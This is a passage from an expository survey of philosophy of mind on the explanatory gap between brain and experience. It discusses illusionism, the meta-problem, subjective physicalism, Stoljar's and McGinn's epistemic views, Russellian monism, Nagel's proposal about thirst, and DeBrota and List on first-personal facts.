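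Frankish borrows an illustration from the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey. A Penrose triangle is a drawing of a solid object that could not exist in three dimensions. Richard Gregory built an ungainly object that looks exactly like this impossible triangle from a single angle. Humphrey suggests that, similarly, a brain state may look unremarkable to a neuroscientist but appear to the person in it to have an impossible property.

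The main argument for illusionism is that if something resists physical explanation and people can detect it only from one perspective, the simplest hypothesis is that it is an illusion. Frankish therefore treats the explanatory gap as evidence that what seems to be left unexplained does not exist. People also can't check their introspection independently, the way they can check their eyesight with a ruler.

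In *Not Disillusioned* (2016), Frankish adds Dennett's argument from change blindness. When two versions of a picture alternate with a brief blank between them, people can fail to notice that a colour keeps changing. If what their experience was like changed each time the colour did, then people can be ignorant of what their own experience is like. If it did not change until they noticed, then what an experience is like seems to depend on what the person having it judges it to be, which is roughly what illusionists say. A realist can accept the first option, since someone who misses a detail of an experience may still be having that experience.

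### Whether pain could be an illusion

A straight stick can look bent in water, but Kripke argued that pain allows no such difference between how it seems and how it is. Philosophy Now's *The Illusion of Illusionism* invites readers to try doubting a toothache while they have one. On this view, someone who seems to themselves to be in agony is feeling something dreadful, whether or not anything is wrong with the tooth. In *The Realist Dilemma*, Beghetto uses the name "No-Gap" for the principle behind the objection, which is that appearance and reality are the same for feelings.

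Illusionists reply that "it seems to me that I am in pain" can mean two things. It can mean that I have a painful feeling, in which case the objector has assumed what illusionists deny. Or it can mean that my brain represents me as having one, so that I am disposed to judge that I do. A brain could do this without any feeling. Frankish accepts that the representation must not have a feel of its own, because otherwise the illusion would contain what he wants to explain away.

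This reply answers the charge of contradiction, but it gives no reason to believe that toothaches are like that. A realist will say that the ache is better evidence than any argument from simplicity, and an illusionist will reply that people under the illusion would be just as certain. White, in *The Hard Problem Isn’t Getting Any Easier*, sympathises with the realist but thinks the exchange ends in stalemate.

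François Kammerer has tried to explain why illusionism is so hard even to make sense of. We ordinarily think that an illusion of something affects us as the real thing would. One way pain affects us is by hurting, so an illusory pain would have to hurt too, and illusionism sounds absurd even if it is true. Chalmers thinks this accounts for some of the resistance to illusionism. But people are equally reluctant to accept the claim that nobody has any experiences, which does not use the word "illusion".

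### Why people say there is a gap

Some people say there is an explanatory gap, and their saying so is behaviour, whether or not the gap exists. The meta-problem is to explain why they say it, ideally without mentioning experience. Chalmers regards this as one of the easier problems about consciousness, since scientists know in principle how to explain behaviour by finding the mechanism that produces it.

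Illusionists have the most to gain from an explanation of why we believe in experiences. If science could fully explain this belief without referring to any experiences, we might wonder why we should trust it. Chalmers considers this the best kind of argument for illusionism. He rejects the view, but says he would hold it if he were a physicalist.

The philosopher David Armstrong proposed a solution by analogy with an old stage trick, in which a cloth hides a woman's head and the audience seems to see a headless woman. He suggested that people make a similar mistake about experience when they fail to notice by introspection that it is a brain process and conclude that introspection shows it is not one. Chalmers objects that people usually avoid such mistakes. When one person's head blocks our view of another's, we do not take the second person to be headless, and someone who has no idea how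 a computer works does not think it is non-physical.

Chalmers tests other proposals by asking whether they would also apply to belief. People know what they believe without observing their brains, and they cannot see how the brain produces those beliefs. Yet few people find the belief that Paris is the capital of France a mystery beyond physics. An explanation based only on our ignorance of brain mechanisms would therefore wrongly imply that beliefs seem as mysterious as experiences.

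Chalmers finds a proposal by Derk Pereboom and others more promising. Vision may mark similar surfaces with the same simple colour because representing their complicated physical properties would be inefficient. Introspection may likewise mark similar brain states with the same simple feel. This could explain why experiences seem to have qualities that beliefs lack. But the proposal does not yet explain why we readily accept that colours, as we see them, are not really on the surfaces of objects, yet find it much harder to accept that the feel of pain is not really in us.

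### An intuition or a failed deduction

Papineau (2019), in *Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'*, noticed that one explanation was missing from Chalmers's list of reasons why people find experience puzzling. Chalmers had argued for over twenty years that the explanatory gap arises because nobody can deduce truths about experience from physical truths, so one would expect him to include that reason in the list.

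Papineau thinks Chalmers was right to leave it out. Many other truths seem impossible to deduce from physics, and they do not puzzle people in the same way. Some philosophers claim that the failure of deduction is deeper with experience, but experts have argued about that for decades without agreeing, so ordinary people are unlikely to be responding to a difference that subtle. Papineau instead attributes their puzzlement to the intuition that mind and brain are distinct, which he thinks people have from the start.

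A physicalist therefore needs to treat the two gaps differently. Papineau accepts that the deduction fails, but denies that this shows experiences are non-physical. He rejects the intuition that mind and brain are distinct as false, and leaves psychologists to find out where it comes from. On his view, pains exist and hurt, and people are wrong only about what pains are.

Chalmers calls this "weak illusionism" and thinks it leaves the main problem untouched, because even if experience is physical, we still do not know why there is anything it is like to be us. Papineau replies that this complaint confuses the two gaps. If it expresses the intuition that experience is distinct from anything physical, he thinks the intuition is mistaken. If it means that we cannot deduce experience from physical facts, he points out that physicalists never claimed to do so. His reply explains why a physicalist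 need not be embarrassed by the question. But someone could ask why C-fibre firing hurts without assuming that the firing and the pain are distinct, and Papineau's reply does not apply to that person.

Frankish attacks the same position from the other side. He doubts that anything worth calling a feel remains once physicalists take away everything about it that resists physics, such as its being private and impossible to describe. White suggests that physicalists can point to the feel by saying that they mean whatever dualists mean by "*that* sensation" and disagree only about its other properties. That seems a reasonable way to establish what an argument is about, provided there is something to point to.

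White doubts that solving the meta-problem would help to decide between these views, because each of them can explain why people report a gap:

- A dualist can say that non-physical experiences help to produce the reports, or regularly accompany the brain processes that do.
- A physicalist like Papineau can say that experiences are among the brain processes that produce them.
- An illusionist can say that brain processes produce them and that there are no experiences.

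White argues that when someone says consciousness is hard to explain, we could not tell which account is correct without already having a view about consciousness. He also thinks dualists can admit that a purely physical process might produce the same words. A rival explanation of some evidence does not show that the first explanation is false.

White is right that the reports alone don't support one view over another, but detailed knowledge of what causes them might still rule out some views. If neuroscientists could trace every such report to a complete chain of physical causes, dualists could no longer say that a non-physical experience fills a gap in the chain. They would have to say that experiences only accompany the physical causes, or that they underlie them, as Russellian monists believe. Even then, Papineau and Frankish could agree about every step in the chain and still disagree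 about whether one of the steps is a feeling.

### How common the intuition is

Papineau says that nearly everybody feels perplexed about how mind and brain are related. Chalmers also assumes that such intuitions are widely shared, but he treats this as a guess that experiments could overturn. Most research on how people think about minds concerns other questions, such as whether young children understand that beliefs can be false.

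In 2018, the psychologists Sara Gottlieb and Tania Lombrozo asked people which phenomena are hard for science to explain. Chalmers reports that people gave relatively high difficulty ratings to phenomena tied to subjective experience, and to those that a person has privileged access to in their own case. This suggests that people other than philosophers also sense a gap. It does not show that the participants thought experience was non-physical, since a physicalist can also expect it to be hard to explain.

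Results of this kind depend heavily on wording. In 2010, Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery found that people were much more willing to say that a robot sees red than that it feels pain. They concluded that ordinary people have no single concept of experience that covers both, and so none that could give rise to the philosophers' problem. Chalmers answers that "see" can simply mean detecting something, which a robot with a camera does, whereas "pain" suggests a feeling. He adds that people could be puzzled about pain or colour without having a general concept of experience.

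In 2013, Maciej Chudek and colleagues reported cross-cultural evidence that people do not merely learn dualism from their culture. But their study was about whether a self could move from one body to another, and someone might believe that it could without ever having wondered why pain feels the way it does.

If the intuition that physical accounts leave experience unexplained turned up in every culture, it would probably come from how human minds work. If it appeared only in some, people would more likely have learned it. Neither result would show whether the intuition is true, since people can all share a false intuition or learn a true one.

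In a survey of philosophers that David Bourget and Chalmers published in 2014, 56% of the target group endorsed physicalism about the mind and 27% rejected it. On zombies, 36% thought them conceivable but impossible, 23% thought them possible, and 16% thought them inconceivable. Only the last group gave the answer that an a priori physicalist needs, so Dennett and the later Jackson were probably in a minority even among physicalists. Surveys measure considered opinions, so a philosopher who gave that answer might still have felt drawn to the opposite one, as Jackson says he does.

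## Whether everything physical can be described from outside

Most arguments about the explanatory gap assume that anyone could learn P, the complete physical truth, from books. Jackson's Mary learns all of it from black-and-white lectures. Nagel likewise treated objectivity as part of what "physical" means. On this view, a physical account describes how things are put together, how they change and what they cause.

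If no physical account could convey the taste of pineapple, a physicalist can ask whether such accounts cover everything physical. Some philosophers hold that we can fully understand certain physical states only by being in them, and others that we do not know all the relevant physical truths. Russellian monists say that physics describes what matter does but not what it is. Nagel now suspects that the mental and the physical are two sides of something for which we have no concept.

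### States one has to be in

Howell (2009), in *The Ontology of Subjective Physicalism*, argues that everything is physical but that no objective theory can help us understand all of it completely. By his standard, which is close to Lee's, a theory is not objective if understanding a state fully requires being in that state or being able to enter it. If nobody can fully understand the taste of pineapple without being able to taste it, no objective theory can fully capture that taste.

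Mary's lectures were objective in this sense. Howell takes her surprise to show that objective theories leave something out, not that the world contains something non-physical. As Churchland pointed out, lectures about non-physical qualia would not have prepared her either. Howell thinks her list of facts was inadequate because it was a list, so adding another fact would not have helped.

Dualists can reply with a dilemma. If Mary grasps a new property when she sees red, physics left out a property. If she does not, her lectures had already taught her everything there was to grasp. Howell answers that she grasps a new *aspect* of a property she already knew about. He compares this to the atoms of ancient theory, which were too small to divide. An atom that takes up space has a front half and a back half. We can think about each half separately, but neither could exist without the other, and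 a complete list of atoms would not need to include the halves. In Howell's view, the feel of a brain state is likewise inseparable from its physical side.

His best argument for this view is about causation. If the feel of pain were a separate property, the brain could apparently produce all the same effects without it. But if the feel is an aspect of a physical property, nobody could remove it and leave that physical property in place to produce those effects.

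However, the comparison with atoms fails in an important respect, because no one can work out from the physical description of a brain state that it has a feel, whereas anyone who knows an atom's size can work out that it has two halves. Howell accepts this. He cannot say why certain physical states have a feel, and he does not expect an objective explanation. He suggests that this may be no more mysterious than our inability to analyse a poem using only mathematics.

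It is debatable whether this is still physicalism. Howell counts physicalism as true if the physical facts guarantee everything else and nothing fundamental is mental, and his view meets that standard. But he says his closest ally may be the property dualist, who thinks experiences are non-physical properties of physical things.

Howell developed the view in a 2013 book. In his review of it, *Consciousness and the Limits of Objectivity*, Brown says physicalists care about whether consciousness fits into the world as water, dirt and stars do. If nobody can explain why a brain state has one felt aspect and not another, consciousness remains an anomaly. Brown would prefer to keep objectivity. He thinks that once Mary has seen red and acquired the concept, she could deduce facts about experience from the physical facts. Like Yetter-Chappell's rewired Mary, she would need the experience only to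 acquire the concept.

Howell takes Mary's acquaintance with red to be physical but leaves it unexplained. In *Review of Consciousness and the limits of objectivity*, McClelland (2013) objects that the mystery of consciousness may just be the mystery of how matter that feels nothing could give rise to acquaintance. Howell shows how an experience could be physical even if no description conveys it, but gives up on explaining the experience physically.

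### Physical truths we do not know

Stoljar, in *The Epistemic Approach to the Problem of Consciousness*, thinks we are ignorant of some type of physical fact that is relevant to experience. He illustrates this with intelligent slugs that live on a mosaic of triangular tiles and tiles shaped like slices of pie. Some of the slices form circles. The slugs can detect triangles and whole circles but not slices. Slug philosophers have good reason to think that circles are made of something simpler, but triangles are the only simpler things they know of, and no arrangement of triangles makes a circle. They may wrongly conclude that circles are a basic feature of their world because they don't know about the slices.

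Stoljar uses this idea against the zombie argument, which starts from the claim that we can conceive of a being that shares all our physical properties but has no experience. If "all" includes properties we do not know about, we are not conceiving of such a being, because we do not know what those properties are. If "all" leaves those properties out, the argument shows only that experience does not follow from the physical facts we know.

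Stoljar discusses historical precedents in an interview with Marshall, *Epistemic Consciousness*, in which philosophers mistook gaps in their own knowledge for gaps in nature. Descartes argued that no purely physical being could use language intelligently, but he had no modern notion of computation. Broad, who devised the case of the archangel and the smell of ammonia, thought that the behaviour of chemical compounds could not be derived from physics. He did not know the quantum theory of chemical bonds.

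Papineau doubts that these precedents help. In a review of Stoljar's *Ignorance and Imagination* (2006) for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he points out that computation and chemical bonding are both matters of what things do. We can easily see how facts of that kind could explain intelligent speech or the behaviour of a compound, but it is much harder to see how more of them could make zombies inconceivable. Stoljar could say that the missing facts are of a quite different kind, but then his precedents would give us less reason to believe that such facts exist.

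Stoljar replies that critics confuse understanding a fact with what that fact guarantees. In the sentence "if John is a number, then John is not in pain", the first half guarantees the second, but someone with no concept of pain could understand only the first. Similarly, a fact that any Martian could understand might guarantee a fact about experience that only humans could understand. Papineau accepts the general point but finds the example unhelpful, because it shows only how a fact can guarantee the absence of pain.

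Stoljar's position is therefore stronger as a defence than as an explanation. He does not claim to know what the missing facts are, and Closer to Truth's *Stoljar’s Epistemic View and Non-Standard Physicalism* reports that he offers an explanation only in the abstract sense that conscious states depend on something more basic. Ignorance could also count against physicalism, since the facts we lack might not be physical. But anyone who says that physics could never explain experience has to make a claim about physics in general, not only about current physics.

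McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?*, makes a bolder claim than Stoljar. He believes that some natural property of the brain accounts for consciousness, but that human beings cannot form a concept of it. He thinks that minds are limited in the concepts they can form, just as no species can perceive every property of things. He argues that neither introspection nor observation of the brain could lead us to a concept that links experience to the brain. We learn about our experiences by introspection, but nothing about the brain. We learn about things in space by observing the brain, and the concepts we invent to explain what we observe will also be about things in space.

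Stoljar objects that McGinn would have to know both where the limits of human knowledge lie and that the solution lies beyond them, and we know neither. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017) quotes McGinn's remark that the link between brain and consciousness strikes us as "miraculous, eerie, even faintly comic". As the title suggests, the objection is that we might be able to state the correct theory even if we could never find it intuitive. Physicists use quantum mechanics successfully, although it is hard to picture what it describes. McGinn could answer that physicists at least have the equations, whereas nobody has the beginnings of a theory that links brain and experience. That is true now, but it doesn't show that we can never find one.

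### What physics leaves unsaid about matter

Bertrand Russell argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that physics reveals only the "causal skeleton of the world". Physicists tell us that electrons repel one another and how strongly, but not what an electron is apart from what it does. Similarly, the rules of chess specify how a bishop moves but not what the piece is made of.

Opponents of standard physicalism, including Chalmers, have turned this observation into an argument about structure and dynamics:

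1. Physics describes only structure and dynamics, meaning how things are put together and how they change and affect one another.
2. From truths about structure and dynamics, one can deduce only more truths about structure and dynamics.
3. Truths about what experiences are like are not just truths about structure and dynamics.
4. So nobody can deduce what experiences are like from physics.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Hard Problem of Consciousness* uses genes to illustrate how scientific explanation normally succeeds. A gene is whatever transmits hereditary traits, and biologists found that stretches of DNA do this. As with heat, this leaves nothing more to explain. According to premise 3, experience is different, since even a complete colour map would not tell a blind reader how red looks.

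If this argument is sound, discoveries like those that Descartes and Broad lacked will not close the gap. But experience might still depend on something physical that physicists do not describe, which is the idea behind Russellian monism. *What is Russellian Monism?*, by Alter and Nagasawa, describes a well-known version in which felt qualities underlie properties such as mass and charge. The view is attractive because physics does not explain what matter is in itself, and experience could be the answer. Experience would then have the place in physics that it otherwise lacks, and a part in causing behaviour.

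*The matter of consciousness* (Alter 2023) defends Jackson's knowledge argument as a route to this view. As in Chalmers's version, Mary also knows whatever she can deduce from the physical truths. Alter takes the physical truths to be structural, meaning that one could state them using only the vocabulary of logic, mathematics, laws of nature and perhaps space and time. He argues that Mary's surprise refutes every standard version of physicalism but not Russellian monism, because she learned nothing from her lectures about the nature of whatever has the structure.

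An a posteriori physicalist will say that structure might determine what red is like even if Mary cannot deduce it, and Brown would say that she lacks only a concept. Stoljar questions the notion of structure itself. He says we know that fish are pleasingly symmetrical, which does not seem to be a fact about logic or causes. Alter could count symmetry as structural because it concerns space. But counting more things as structural leaves less that could account for experience. If "structural" covers everything except experience, then premise 3 gives no independent reason to think that experience is special.

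Russellian monists also face the combination problem. William James described it in 1890 by imagining twelve men, each given one word of a sentence. However hard each man thinks about his word, nobody is thinking about the whole sentence. Suppose every particle in the brain of someone eating pineapple has a tiny experience of its own. It is unclear how billions of these could add up to a single experience of something sweet and sharp, or why the particles in the pineapple do not also add up to a single experience.

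According to Nagel, the early atomists had a clear idea of how small objects make up a large one, because shapes fit together in space. We have no comparable idea of how small conscious subjects could make up a larger one. It seems possible to imagine all the tiny experiences without the large one, just as it seems possible to imagine a brain without experience. Russellian monists may therefore have replaced the explanatory gap between brain and experience with one between small experiences and large ones.

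Some of them reply that the hidden properties are "protophenomenal", meaning that they are not experiences themselves but produce experience in the right arrangement. This avoids positing billions of tiny subjects. Alter and Coleman note in *Russellian Physicalism and Protophenomenal Properties* that Russellian monism has a physicalist variety. But we know nothing about protophenomenal properties except that they are supposed to produce experience, so it is hard to say how they would explain it. The view is close to Stoljar's claim that we lack some relevant facts, but adds that these facts are not structural.

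Others start from the whole universe instead of its parts. In a review of Philip Goff's 2017 book *Consciousness and Fundamental Reality*, Sharma explains that Goff favours cosmopsychism, the view that the universe as a whole is conscious and that our experiences derive from its experience. Goff avoids having to explain how many subjects combine into one, but he still has to explain how one subject could contain many others who are unaware of each other's experiences.

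### Nagel on thirst

Closer to Truth's *Nagel's Mind and Cosmos* sets out an argument that Nagel published in 1979. Its four premises are that there are no immaterial souls, that mental states are real, that they do not reduce to physical properties, and that every property of a complex thing derives from the properties of its parts. If all four are true, a conscious animal's mental states must derive from some mental properties of its parts, which is a form of panpsychism.

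In the second essay of the 2024 anniversary edition, Nagel calls panpsychism "dualism all the way down", because it adds mental properties to physical ones at every level. He prefers the hypothesis that a conscious state and its brain state are inseparable aspects of one thing, which our mental and physical concepts each describe incompletely. He agrees with Chalmers that we can clearly conceive of zombies, but he thinks this is because our concepts are incomplete, not because zombies are really possible.

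Nagel hopes for a theory that would explain the connection between mind and brain as physics explains the connection between a gas's pressure and its temperature. If a gas is in a sealed container of fixed size, its pressure rises with its temperature. Once we know that both depend on the kinetic energy of the gas molecules, we can see that the pressure has to rise. Someone who knew them only as readings on two instruments might think that a law happened to connect two separate properties. Nagel's theory could not work in quite the same way, because reducing pressure and temperature to molecules replaces one physical description with another. The more basic property he is looking for would be neither physical nor mental in the usual sense.

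He suggests how one might look for it, using thirst as an example. Dehydration causes thirst, and thirst causes drinking, but several things come between them:

1. Detectors in the body register changes in the volume of the blood and the concentration of the fluid around the cells.
2. Signals from these detectors contribute to a state of the brain.
3. That state sends signals along other pathways, which make the person find water and drink.

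The connections between thirst and what happens outside the brain could easily fail. Someone with damaged detectors might be dehydrated without feeling thirsty, and someone who is paralysed might feel thirsty without being able to drink. Nagel proposes following the causes inwards and the effects back to their source until we reach the central state where they meet. There, nothing comes between the feeling and its immediate physical effects in the brain, so no connection is left that could fail. He conjectures that thirst is what this state is like from the inside, and that its tendency to produce those effects is the same state from the outside. In his view, thirst could no more exist without that tendency than an object could weigh a pound without tending to move a scale.

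This would preserve the ordinary belief that thirst makes us drink. If the feeling and the brain state are one thing, neither has to act on the other, and they have the same causes and effects. Nagel's idea resembles Howell's talk of aspects, but Howell thinks physics already mentions the property that has both aspects, whereas Nagel thinks we have yet to discover it.

Removing the intermediate steps explains why thirst and drinking can occur without each other, but not why the central state feels like anything. We can apparently still imagine a zombie with the same central state. Nagel says he has only described what a successful theory would be like, and does not claim to have made his proposal comprehensible. He adds that the theory would also need a new account of how parts make up wholes, in which the parts might be processes rather than small pieces of brain.

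He concedes that if scientists could explain everything from dehydration to drinking equally well in purely physical terms, there would be no good reason to prefer his monism to the view that experience is a side effect of the brain. His view therefore depends on this kind of explanation failing, whereas most physicalists expect it to succeed. He recommends starting with basic feelings such as pain, hunger and thirst, because they are linked most directly to behaviour.

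Although Nagel thinks the physical sciences are incomplete, he still hopes that an expanded science could give one account of one natural order.

### Facts that hold only for someone

Perhaps no single account could include everything. DeBrota and List (2026) point out in *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism* that physicalists and most dualists both assume that all facts belong to one objective world. DeBrota and List argue that this assumption conflicts with two others, that there is more than one conscious subject and that each has first-personal facts.

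List gives himself as an example. While writing, he can truly think "I am seeing a beige computer screen", and you can probably think, just as truly, "I am not seeing a beige computer screen". If both thoughts state facts that hold without qualification, a single coherent world cannot contain both facts.

Most philosophers would answer that the only fact here is that Christian List is seeing a beige screen, which is true for everyone. He merely has a special way of expressing it, as John does when he realises "I am in Amsterdam". DeBrota and List reply that I could read a complete list of such impersonal facts without learning which person on it I am. Anyone who accepts both first-personal facts and other minds has to give up part of the ordinary picture of reality. DeBrota and List describe three ways to do this, and each changes the ideal of a single book that records every fact.

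| What one gives up | What reality is like | What replaces the book |
|---|---|---|
| Facts hold without qualification | Some facts hold only relative to a subject | A look-up table |
| The world is coherent | One world consists of fragments that contradict each other | A postmodern novel |
| There is only one world | Each subject has a world | A library with one book for each subject |

DeBrota and List doubt that relative facts are enough, because a table of what is true for each person still leaves out which person I am. List prefers the library, which is a drastic option, but they find the same three options in quantum mechanics, where, under certain assumptions, measurement results also do not fit into one objective world. They suggest that giving up objectivism may seem less extreme if two separate problems give us reason to do so, not that quantum mechanics explains consciousness.

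The argument is probably not about experience. "I weigh seventy kilograms" is true when one person thinks it and false when another does, so the same conflict arises for facts that have nothing to do with how anything feels. First-personal facts, if there are any, may settle whose experience this is without explaining why it feels as it does. The library would contain a book for each person who has ever eaten a pineapple, and someone who had never tasted one could read all of those books and still not know what pineapple tastes like.
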